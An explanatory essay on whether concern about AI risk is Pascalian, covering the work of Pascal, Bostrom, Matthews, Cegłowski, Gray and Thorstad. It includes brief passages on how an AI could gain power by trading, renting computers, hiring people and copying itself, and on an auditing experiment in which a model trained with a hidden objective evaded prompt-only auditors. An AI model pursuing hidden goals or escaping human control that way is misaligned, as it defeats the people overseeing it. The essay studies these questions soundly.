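# Is concern about AI risk Pascalian? Cegłowski, Thorstad and other critics, and the replies to them

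## What makes an argument Pascalian?

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some philosophers, computer scientists and donors count advanced artificial intelligence (AI) among its main sources and argue that governments and charities should spend far more on AI safety, the work of making sure that AI systems do what people intend. Part of their case is that extinction would kill everyone now alive and prevent all later generations from existing, so even a slight reduction in the risk could be worth a great deal.

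Critics often liken the case for worrying about AI risk to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that the chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. Maciej Cegłowski, a software developer, and Dylan Matthews, a journalist, objected that the case for AI safety multiplies a tiny, speculative probability by enormous stakes. The philosopher David Thorstad instead argues that longtermists, who regard improving the far future as a key moral priority of our time, overstate the value of reducing existential risk. He also thinks the probability of an AI catastrophe is overstated. His argument does not depend on ignoring small probabilities, but the comparison with Pascal raises the question of whether we should ignore them. To judge that comparison, we need to know what is wrong with Pascal's reasoning and with the thought experiments that later writers built on it.

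### The wager and the mugging

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 1 in 10 chance of paying $50 has an expected value of $5. Choosing the act with the highest expected value is a natural rule for someone spending money on behalf of others, and it leads to sensible choices in everyday cases.

The expected value rule has stranger implications when probabilities are tiny and prizes are huge. A 10⁻²⁰ chance of gaining 10⁴⁰ units of value has an expected value of 10²⁰ units, so the rule ranks it equally with a guaranteed 10²⁰ units, even though anyone who takes the gamble will almost surely end up with nothing. If the prize were ten times larger, the rule would favour the gamble.

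In *The Wager*, Pascal argues that the believer stakes something finite, the conduct of one earthly life, against "an infinitely happy life to gain". Any probability of God's existence above zero, multiplied by an infinite reward, gives an infinite expected value, so the size of the probability doesn't matter. A well-known reply is that there are many possible gods, one of whom might reward only atheists. If every option carries some chance of an infinite reward, expected value no longer favours any of them.

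In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave a version of Pascal's wager without infinities. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3, which is still far smaller than the stranger's number, is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with that many layers.

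Yudkowsky's worry was about Solomonoff induction, a formal way of assigning probabilities that halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. A few extra bits can describe a vastly larger number of victims, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. We also can't count on the possibilities to cancel out, as rival gods do in Pascal's wager. Unless the chance that paying saves the victims exactly equals the chance that paying dooms them, the difference, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs every ordinary consideration. Yudkowsky had no solution, though he was sure that he would not pay.

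Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story as a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet and offers to repay its contents many times over. Pascal gives him a 1 in 1,000 chance of being honest. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, Pascal sensibly answers that the larger promise is less believable. The mugger then claims to have magical powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will use them as promised at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra days of happy life for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 100 days, and Pascal would give up only one. He sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

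Pascal's mistake is to abandon the good answer he gave at the start, which was to lower the probability as the offer grew. He fixes a probability before he hears the final offer and does not lower it afterwards. His first answer would have been enough against Bostrom's mugger, since Pascal could put the chance of a reward of 10¹⁸ days below 10⁻¹⁸. Yudkowsky's version is harder to escape because his number is too large to be offset by any penalty a listener would normally apply.

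In both stories the stranger offers no useful evidence, and the only reason to agree is the size of the promise. This suggests defining an argument as Pascalian if it recommends an act only because a minute probability is multiplied by enormous stakes. Neither high stakes nor a low probability is enough by itself to make an argument Pascalian.

### Small probabilities in ordinary life

People often act on small probabilities. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, and such a failure causes a crash in well under one in a million flights. Airlines nevertheless buy aircraft that can land on the remaining engine, and pilots rehearse the failure in simulators although most of them will never face it. Hardly anyone would call these precautions Pascalian. Voters in a national election have a similarly small chance of casting the deciding vote. One can argue that airlines overspend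 on safety or that voting wastes an afternoon, but the way to settle either question is to weigh the benefits against the money or time spent.

A fixed cut-off, such as ignoring any probability below one in a hundred thousand, has a further problem: the size of a probability depends on how one divides up the choice. Suppose that crossing a road without looking carries an eight in a million chance of serious injury. A person who did it once a day for fifty years would have about a 14% chance of being hurt, yet the cut-off would permit each crossing and therefore the whole habit.

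None of this shows that every low-probability, high-stakes bet is a good one. An earlier draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a paper defending the priority of the far future, concedes this, noting that not all insurance contracts are worth buying. How people treat a probability of one in a million is also little guide to how to treat one in 10²⁰. There may be no sharp line between those two figures at which a probability becomes Pascalian.

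### The chance of catastrophe and the chance of preventing it

Defenders of AI safety often answer the charge by saying the probability of an AI catastrophe is not small, though estimates vary widely. This answer conflates the baseline probability, which is the probability that the catastrophe happens if nothing more is done, with the difference-making probability, which is the amount by which a given act or grant lowers the baseline.

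The philosopher Elliott Thornley illustrated the gap with a thought experiment in April 2026. Imagine that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You think it extremely unlikely that he can, but he says the number of souls at stake is more than large enough to make up for that. When you object that this sounds like Pascal's mugging, he replies that it cannot be, since the chance of hell is 50%. His reply fails because the 50% is the chance that everyone goes to hell, and almost nothing suggests that handing over your wallet would change the result.

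Thornley concluded that a high chance of doom does not answer the Pascalian charge, because the charge concerns the probability that one person's actions make a difference. This seems right. He also thinks that the charge fails, because one person's chance of helping to avert an AI catastrophe is not so small. He argued that the situation is unsettled and that almost anyone is within about four introductions of a president or the head of an AI company. His view of that chance is a rough judgement with no numerical estimate, and being a few introductions away from powerful people is weak evidence of influence over them.

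The Oxford philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, assume a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century, which they regard as highly conservative, and estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. The baseline probability is then 1 in 1,000, and the difference-making probability of the full $1 billion is at least 1 in 100,000. If every dollar reduces the risk equally, a gift of $10,000 lowers it by at least one in ten billion.

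A 1 in 10 billion chance sounds Pascalian and a 1 in 100,000 chance does not, yet the billion dollars is made up of 100,000 gifts that each have the smaller chance. As with the careless crossings, a rule that rejected each gift for its tiny probability would reject the whole programme. This is also why the baseline probability answers the charge better for a government than for a donor. A government can plausibly change a large risk by a noticeable amount, so once it accepts that the risk is large, it needs little more to rebut the charge. A donor also has to show that the programme works and that the gift adds to it.

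Bostrom's mugger either keeps his promise or does nothing, whereas work on AI safety might backfire, and people in the field disagree about which projects make matters worse. The relevant figure is therefore the chance of averting a catastrophe minus the chance of causing one, as Thornley accepted when a reader raised the point. If the two chances are close, the difference can be much smaller than either, and it can be negative.

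### Measured and guessed probabilities

Asteroid defence is a useful comparison because physical evidence helps us estimate at least one of the probabilities. In 1996 NASA began the Spaceguard Survey, which tracks asteroids near the Earth to find any on a collision course. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, uses the historical record to put the chance of an impact per century at about 1 in 5,000 for objects between 1 and 10 kilometres across and about 1 in 1.5 million for larger ones.

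Building on this work, Greaves and MacAskill assume that an impact by one of the larger objects would have a 1% chance of ending humanity, and that advance warning would cut that chance by 5%. Multiplying 1 in 1.5 million by 1% and then by 5% gives a reduction in extinction risk of about 1 in 3 billion. The survey had cost $71 million by 2012, so each $100 reduced the risk by roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. They expect $100 spent on AI safety to reduce extinction risk by about 2,000 times as much.

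Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, reports their estimate for early asteroid detection as fourteen cents per life saved. The June 2021 version of their paper gives three estimates, which depend on how many people the future will hold:

| Expected future people | Lives saved per $100 | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 500 million | far below one cent |
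| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 500 | about 20 cents |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 0.05 | about $2,000 |

For comparison, they put the cost of saving a life with antimalarial bednets at about $4,000.

The fourteen-cent figure is much less certain than the asteroid record behind it, because only the impact rate was measured. The 1% is an assumption, Newberry calls the 5% a placeholder, and the choice of estimate for the size of the future alone changes the result by a factor of ten billion.

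Still, the case for the survey does not depend on astronomical numbers. Newberry also calculates the cost per life saved without counting future generations. An object between 1 and 10 kilometres across might kill 1.9 billion people. With a 1 in 5,000 chance of impact, the same 5% chance of averting the harm, and a later, higher cost figure of $600 million, the survey would cost about $31,600 per life saved. Bednets save lives for much less, but Newberry notes that governments commonly value a life at around $9 million. A government could therefore fund the survey on ordinary cost-benefit grounds, so the argument for it is not Pascalian, however small the probabilities are. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad allows that the longtermist calculation may be right for this survey, though he regards it as a special case.

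A measured probability also changes as people gather more observations. Once surveys had tracked most of the large asteroids, the estimated chance of a collision with one of the largest over the next century fell from 1 in 1.5 million to 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill say they have no hard quantitative evidence to guide estimates of cost-effectiveness for AI safety, and they rely on experts' judgement and their own.

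### Karnofsky's objection to rough estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011) that a donor should combine any estimate with a prior, meaning what the donor had reason to expect before seeing it. He held that the rougher the estimate, the closer the result should stay to the prior, so a donor should not take an estimate that is mostly guesswork at face value, even if it is as likely to be too low as too high.

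One of Karnofsky's examples is a beer-ranking website that treats each beer as if it had ten additional reviews at the site-wide average of 3.66 stars. Three five-star reviews then give a beer a rating of about 3.97, and a hundred give it about 4.88. For charities he proposed a more general formula. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow normal distributions (bell curves), the adjusted mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the original estimate, with each weighted by one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation).

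Suppose that past experience suggests a typical grant does 1 unit of good, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone now presents a grant with an estimated value of 1,000 units and a standard error, the typical size of the mistake in the estimate, of 1,000. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of one millionth:

(1 × 1 + 0.000001 × 1,000) / (1 + 0.000001) ≈ 1.001

The very high estimate has raised the expected value by a thousandth of a unit. If the standard error had been 10, the expected value would have been about 10.9, and if it had been 1, the expected value would have been 500.5.

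If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the mugger makes a claim of size X whose error is also of size X, the formula gives an adjusted value of X/(X² + 1). This is just under 1/X, so a more extravagant promise is worth less. Karnofsky contrasted this with the seemingly cautious approach of assuming a 99.99% chance that the whole estimate is wrong. That leaves 0.0001 × X, which still grows without limit as the mugger raises the offer.

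The result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. Toby Ord, a philosopher who replied beneath the post, agreed that one should adjust estimates towards a prior but denied that a normal or log-normal distribution is the right one for mugging cases. Under the normal prior above, a grant worth 1,000 units is 999 standard deviations from the mean, which makes such a grant almost impossible. If instead one grant in a thousand is worth 1,000 units and the rest are worth 1, an estimate of 1,000 with a standard error of 100 makes it practically certain that the grant is one of the exceptional ones. The normal prior adjusts the same estimate to only 1.1. A donor who thinks that a few causes are vastly better than the rest will therefore discount a large estimate much less than Karnofsky's formula does. Karnofsky said that he trusted his intuitions more than the formal framework, and that the choice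 of prior is open to dispute.

He also agreed, in a later exchange with a critic, that the adjustment does not defeat existential risk charities in general. He thought it defeats a charity that relies on the size of the stakes and gives no strong arguments that it can make an impact. He added that good evidence can quickly raise a very low starting probability. If someone is about to name a random whole number between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰, the chance of any particular number is tiny, but hearing the person name it is enough to make it likely. An existential risk charity can likewise earn support by giving evidence that its work will have an effect.

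## What did Cegłowski and Matthews object to, and how were they answered?

Dylan Matthews objected in *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (Vox, 2015), after attending an effective altruism conference at a Google campus in California. Effective altruists try to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Matthews admired their work on global poverty and factory farming but worried that the movement was increasingly funding computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several attendees told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

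The usual answer to his doubts was that even a minute chance of reducing AI risk beats poverty relief, because 10⁵² future people are at stake. The figure comes from Bostrom, who estimated that humanity could have that many hundred-year lives ahead of it if it settles other solar systems and learns to run human minds on computers. Bostrom gave the estimate a 1% chance of being correct. He concluded that lowering existential risk by as little as 10⁻²⁰ (a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point) has an expected value of 10²⁰ lives. The figures Matthews quoted actually multiply out to more than that:

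10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

A discrepancy of a factor of ten billion does not change the conclusion, which suggests that the argument depends very little on what we know about AI.

Matthews replied that the same logic could defend almost anything. In a passage that Ball (2021) reprinted in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)*, he imagined a wizard who says humans will go extinct unless you give him $10 to cast a spell. By that logic, you should pay however little you believe him, because 10⁵² lives are at stake, as in Pascal's mugging. Matthews also complained that people make these probabilities up. A $1,000 donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky founded, might reduce the risk by 10⁻¹⁷ or by 10⁻⁶⁶. With 10⁵² lives at stake, the first figure makes the donation worth 10³⁵ lives and the second makes it worth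 practically nothing. Matthews did not believe anyone could tell which figure was closer.

### The replies to Matthews

Scott Alexander answered in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) that Matthews's lower figure, 10⁻⁶⁶, is not a believable estimate of anything. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado lifts him into the air, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up. The researcher has also just won his second lottery in a row, and Trump and Sanders have tied in an election. Alexander's rough probabilities for these events multiply to 10⁻⁶⁵, which is ten times Matthews's lower figure.

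Alexander is right about 10⁻⁶⁶, but the argument that Matthews heard is still Pascalian, because it would justify donating even if the chance of success were tiny. If bednets save a life for about $4,000, then $1,000 saves a quarter of a life. With 10⁵² lives at stake, the same donation to MIRI does better as long as it has more than about one chance in 4 × 10⁵² of preventing extinction. A donor who put the chance at 10⁻⁴⁰ would still have to give. Matthews also pointed out that the donation could do harm, because safety research often involves AI research, which might bring the disaster closer.

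Alexander added that people worried about AI risk neither depend on this argument nor use it often. Carey (2015), in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, wrote that MIRI had disowned it years earlier. But an attendee who commented on Carey's post confirmed that people at the conference had used it. Matthews was therefore describing an argument that people really made, but one that poorly represents the best case for AI safety.

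Carey's better point was that Matthews had given reasons for uncertainty but none for a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁵. Matthews doubted that human-level AI was possible and that intelligence alone would give a computer power over people. Carey thought that someone with such doubts should guess closer to 50%. That is reasonable for a yes-or-no question such as whether human-level AI is possible, but not for whether a $1,000 donation will prevent a catastrophe, since a small gift is unlikely to change a large outcome.

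Carey turned to Robert Wiblin for the second kind of question. Wiblin had compared the two activities in *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* (2012). He put the chance that a volunteer swings a US presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and noted that nobody dismisses campaigning for combining a low probability with a high payoff. The figure for AI safety is similar if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% and 1,000 researchers could together remove a tenth of it. Each researcher would then reduce the chance of catastrophe by an average of 1 in 200,000. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that would save 40,000 lives in expectation, without counting anyone in the future. If these guesses are a hundred times too optimistic, it would still save 400.

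This calculation starts from guesses, whereas the campaign figure draws on vote totals, so Matthews's objection to invented numbers is still partly justified. His objection applies most strongly to the assumption that the research helps at all.

In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews wrote that he had been wrong to dismiss the technology. (He now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which supports AI safety work.) His reversal raises the baseline probability of catastrophe, since a technology that never arrives can't cause one. He did not return to the objection about the wizard and the 10⁵² lives, which never depended on AI failing to arrive.

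His post contains some evidence about whether individuals can make a difference. The people he met in 2015 included Chris Olah, who more or less founded the study of what happens inside neural networks, and Amanda Askell, who went on to shape the personality of the AI model Claude. Their careers show that a few people in a small field can become influential. It is harder to say whether they lowered the risk, and readers who commented on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post disagreed about whether safety work had done so.

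### Cegłowski's arguments on the merits

Maciej Cegłowski had a broader target. His talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), which he gave in Zagreb on 29 October 2016, took aim at Bostrom's 2014 book of the same name. He ascribed six premises to Bostrom:

1. Thinking minds exist.
2. The brain is an ordinary, if very complicated, arrangement of matter.
3. Many other kinds of mind are possible, including far more intelligent ones.
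4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics.
6. Whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself.

Together these lead to the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

In January 2017, MIRI published a point-by-point reply by Matthew Gray, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*. The institute's February 2017 newsletter introduced him as Matthew Graves, a new staff writer. Gray thought Cegłowski had laid out Bostrom's case well but overstated the sixth premise. Bostrom claims only that self-improvement would be useful for many goals. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means.

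Cegłowski first objected that "intelligence" is vague. We can define it only by pointing to ourselves, he said, so we don't know whether it can be maximised. He suggested that anything much smarter than a person might be crippled by despair. Gray answered that the worry about AI doesn't depend on the word. The abilities that let people build submarines and particle accelerators evolved for other purposes, so some problem-solving skills carry over to new fields, and a machine with more of them would be better at planning, invention and conflict. This answers the complaint about definitions, but it leaves open how far such skills can grow.

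Cegłowski also doubted that intelligence brings power. He argued that Stephen Hawking, though brilliant, could not have persuaded an unwilling cat to get into a carrier, and that an AI on a server would likewise have to talk people into things. Gray replied that an internet connection is enough to trade shares, rent computers and hire staff, who could catch the cat. People also act on abstract reasoning, which makes them easier to persuade than cats. The example is also weak because Hawking and the cat have no common language, whereas an AI trained on human writing can talk to us in ours.

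Cegłowski also objected to Bostrom's claim that a very intelligent system could have a very simple goal, such as making as many paper clips as possible. He thought that complex minds probably have complex motivations, and that a paper clip maximiser would be more likely to write poems about paper clips than to destroy the universe. Gray's counterexample was a corporation, a complicated organisation that may have the single aim of maximising its net present value. He added that complex goals need not be humane. This last point seems decisive against Cegłowski's conclusion, because he needs the AI's motives to be harmless as well as complex, though it doesn't show which motives an AI is likely to have.

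One of Cegłowski's arguments against self-improvement compares it to brain surgery. He can't find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it and repeat the procedure until he is the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived, because brains are too interconnected, and he suspected that artificial minds would be too. Gray pointed out that a program, unlike a brain, can patch itself and restart when it finds a faster way to do its calculations, or copy itself onto more hardware. But a faster program is not necessarily a better researcher, and successive gains may shrink. If the first improvement adds 10 points to some measure of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Thorstad draws on similar doubts in his case against the singularity hypothesis.

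The other argument is named after *Gilligan's Island*, a television comedy about castaways. Cegłowski said that capability belongs to whole civilisations, and that Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip if stranded on a desert island. Gray answered that AI systems can copy themselves and share whatever one of them learns, so a rack of servers could hold whole villages of Einsteins. This would solve the castaways' shortage of colleagues, but not their lack of mines, factories and suppliers, for which an AI would at first depend on people.

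### Tiny probabilities and the outside view

Cegłowski called these inside arguments because they engage with the case on its merits. He distinguished them from outside arguments, which concern the people who hold a belief and how it affects them. If strangers in funny robes come to your door and make an irrefutable case that a UFO is on its way, you should believe them on the inside view, but on the outside view you are talking to a cult.

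Cegłowski makes the Pascalian charge in his outside arguments, under the heading of grandiosity: "Enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities are the hallmark of AI alarmism." As evidence he quotes Bostrom's description of the stakes, in which the happiness of future minds, at one teardrop of joy per life, fills the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. Cegłowski gives no probability. Earlier in the talk he says that Bostrom considers an intelligence explosion "both dangerous and inevitable" on modest assumptions, and Bostrom's book presents disaster as a likely default. Even if Bostrom is badly wrong about this, the probability he claims is not tiny. The charge fits the calculation that Matthews quoted much better, since the tiny number there is the amount by which someone reduces the risk.

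Gray did not make this point. On grandiosity, he addresses only whether we live at a pivotal time, and he does not discuss multiplying enormous numbers by tiny probabilities. He grants that living at such a time would be surprising, but says that pivotal times have occurred before, such as the invention of agriculture, and that enough evidence should convince us we are in another.

Cegłowski also called belief in superintelligence a religion. He said its believers imagine building an all-powerful being that might grant them immortality, feel they must act now, and need money. Gray answered that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that you have to look at the arguments and the results to tell them apart. He thought outside arguments are too easy to use against views that are unusual but correct. If the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion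 lives, people taking the outside view would have dismissed him, since hardly anyone in history could truthfully say the same.

Gray is partly right. Suppose that one in 1,000 groups predicting a transformation of the world is correct, and that 90% of the mistaken groups and 45% of the correct ones look like cults. Learning that a group looks like a cult then lowers the chance that it is correct from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,000. If the group also has an argument of a kind that correct groups are 100 times more likely to produce, the chance rises to about 1 in 21, so a good inside argument can easily outweigh a cultish appearance.

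The difficulty is recognising a good argument. Cegłowski described himself as incredibly persuadable. He used to listen to a late-night radio show about conspiracies while driving home from the airport, and would arrive convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. If a listener finds false arguments just as convincing as true ones, hearing a convincing argument is no evidence, and the chance should stay at 1 in 2,000. Such a listener does well to rely on the outside view, even though it would have been wrong about Borlaug.

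Matthews's change of mind is a real case of the outside view failing. He wrote in 2026 that he had been sceptical largely because mainstream scientists, insurers and financial institutions were silent, and he had expected them to react if AI were such a big deal. This is only one case, and he also mentioned the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, as an example of speculation going badly wrong.

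Some of Cegłowski's outside arguments, even if correct, have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. He accused believers of megalomania and of treating other people as pawns. Gray replied that we wouldn't set the budget for nuclear security by how much we liked the temperament of the physicist Leó Szilárd.

Cegłowski wanted programmers to work instead on surveillance and the power of those who control it. He said that companies were putting microphones in people's homes to collect training data, and that the people in charge of this system were "distracted by a crazy idea". Gray thought attention to one danger would probably draw attention to related ones, though he gave no evidence. Concerns about AI risk and about the power of those who control technology also overlap more than Cegłowski allowed. Carey had pointed out a year earlier that an extremely powerful AI would let one person dominate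 everyone else even if it only did as it was told.

### How two of the talk's claims have fared

People still recommend the talk. In June 2026 Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* summarised it approvingly. Two of the talk's claims about the technology can now be compared with later developments.

Cegłowski said that AI was succeeding because companies trained relatively simple neural networks on massive amounts of data, and that such networks offered nothing to tweak repeatedly "short of retraining on even more data". Counterexamples appeared within about a year. The institute's newsletter of February 2017 reported that Google researchers were working on software to do part of a machine-learning expert's job. In December, MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) pointed to the rapid progress of Go-playing programs, the latest of which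 had learned by playing against itself instead of from human games.

The reasoning models that followed are stronger evidence. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026), models optimised to reason were a lot better at mathematics, logic and coding. This training relies heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, so developers can improve a model without collecting more human writing. Because AI systems are software, a model that codes better can also help build its successor. Cegłowski was wrong that only more data would help. But the singularity hypothesis also requires that improvements keep leading to further improvements instead of fading.

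Cegłowski also called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", meaning that it was fun to think about but impossible to test by experiment with the technology of the time. Gray conceded that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was a huge problem. Researchers can now test some of the component claims. Commenters on the forum copy of Matthews's post discussed an experiment in which four teams examined a language model that its developers had trained to have a hidden objective. Three teams had access to the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

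One commenter compared this to killing cancer cells in a petri dish. The comparison is fair, since the researchers had planted the objective themselves in a model that posed no great danger. But people can now investigate some questions about AI risk by experiment, such as whether a model has a hidden goal and whether outsiders can detect it. Nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle whether a superintelligent system would escape human control.

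## Does Thorstad show that the value of reducing existential risk is overstated?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, writes the blog Reflective Altruism. Matthews distrusted the tiny probability in the longtermist calculation, whereas Thorstad mainly questions the enormous number that longtermists multiply it by. For the sake of argument, he accepts that we should maximise expected value and that the total view is right, meaning that a future is better the more welfare it contains, so adding happy people improves it. He sets aside objections to these assumptions and to acting on very small probabilities because he wants to persuade people who reject those objections. If he is right, even someone willing to pay Pascal's mugger should think that longtermists have miscalculated.

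### Three mistakes

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad starts from a calculation by Bostrom. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives a hundred years, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then save 10⁸ lives in expectation.

Thorstad objects that this treats extinction as a danger that humanity faces only once. He distinguishes the period risk (the risk within one century) from the cumulative risk (the risk of at least one catastrophe over many centuries). If the period risk is always r, humanity survives N centuries with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. A billion years is ten million centuries, so r can be no higher than about 1.8 in a million if humanity is to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long. (The 2023 working paper gives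 1.6, an error that does not affect the argument.) Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20%, about 100,000 times higher. The reduction that Bostrom calls tiny would therefore require an enormous fall in the risk per century, sustained over millions of centuries.

That conclusion depends on the risk staying constant. If the risk is 20% in every century, lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ saves only about 50 lives in expectation. If the risk instead falls to one in a hundred million in each later century, the same reduction saves about 95 million, which is close to Bostrom's figure.

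The second mistake is to ignore background risk, the danger from everything other than the threat in question. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 the value of spending $250 billion on biosecurity. They assumed that the money would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%, and that Earth would otherwise support ten billion people at a time for a million years, or 10¹⁶ life-years. In their most favourable case, the biological risk is 2% per century, so the spending saves 2% × 1% × 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10¹² life-years, at 12.5 cents each.

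But if the total risk from all sources is 20% per century, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries, not ten thousand. Thorstad calculates that the cost then rises to $50 per life-year if the spending lowers biological risk in every future century, and to $250 if it lowers the risk only in this century. His benchmark is about $100 per life-year, based on GiveWell's estimates for the best global health charities, so biosecurity is less cost-effective than those charities only after both corrections. It compares far worse under Millett and Snyder-Beattie's other two models, which estimate a much lower biological risk.

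Thorstad has shown that the 12.5-cent figure could be 2,000 times too low, but biosecurity could still be a good investment for a government, since many governments value a life-year at tens of thousands of dollars. If the total risk is only 1% per century, the cost in the most favourable case is $50 or less, which again beats his benchmark.

Thorstad's third complaint is that longtermists estimate how many people a planet or galaxy could support rather than how many are likely to live there. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the figure settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. MacAskill had illustrated humanity's potential with a future of 5 × 10¹⁶ people. Geruso and Spears's projection extends current trends over many centuries, so it is weak evidence about the distant future.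 It also leaves out digital minds, which Thorstad concedes might be much more likely than humans to fill the available space. Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² relies on such minds, so falling birth rates do little to reduce it.

Thorstad makes a similar adjustment to a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. If settlers instead spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving on, expansion is twenty times slower. Reducing extinction risk then beats global health spending only if the risk in each later century is below about 0.15%, compared with 1.3% in Tarsney's version.

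### Why a high risk doesn't make reducing it more valuable

Thorstad works this out more fully in *High risk, low reward* (2023), starting from a simple model by Toby Ord. Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth v and that the risk of extinction is r in each. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20%, the future is worth four centuries like this one. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

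Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v

The level of risk cancels out. Halving a 20% risk this century adds ten percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v, and halving a 2% risk adds one percentage point to the chance of a future worth 50v. Both gains equal v/2, or half the value of a century. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century's value, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

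In this model, a higher existential risk leaves the case for reducing it unchanged if efforts remove a fixed fraction of the risk, and weakens the case if they remove a fixed number of percentage points. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2% and 0.05v when it is 20%. Many people assume instead that the case gets stronger as the risk gets higher.

More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 4.5v. If value does not grow but the cut applies to every future century, the cut is worth five-ninths of v.

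A later fall in the risk makes much more difference. If the risk drops to s after this century, surviving the century is worth v/s instead of v/r, and the gain becomes

f × r × v/s = f × v × r/s

With r = 0.2 and s = 0.0001, that is 2,000 times as much as before. The Time of Perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, is the claim that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Someone who thinks that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value more or less has to rely on this hypothesis.

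The fall must also come soon, because every extra century at 20% leaves a smaller chance of reaching safety. Thorstad gives these values for a 10% cut in this century's risk:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

### Reasons to expect a safer future

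Thorstad considers three arguments for the hypothesis. One is that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, as Sagan and Ord hoped. Thorstad finds this too vague, and he doubts that the virtues Ord lists would be enough. For example, India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so a united humanity would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either does now. That might make safety almost seven times as important to it, but the risk would have to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands for the hypothesis to hold.

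Thorstad has a higher opinion of an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies spend more on safety because extra consumption matters less to them. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the threats that worry longtermists most, AI and engineered pandemics, come from new technology. It also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally. The third argument is that settling other planets would protect humanity. This would help against asteroids, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at 1 in 10,000 over the next century and the total risk at 1 in 6. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop a machine able to take over the Earth.

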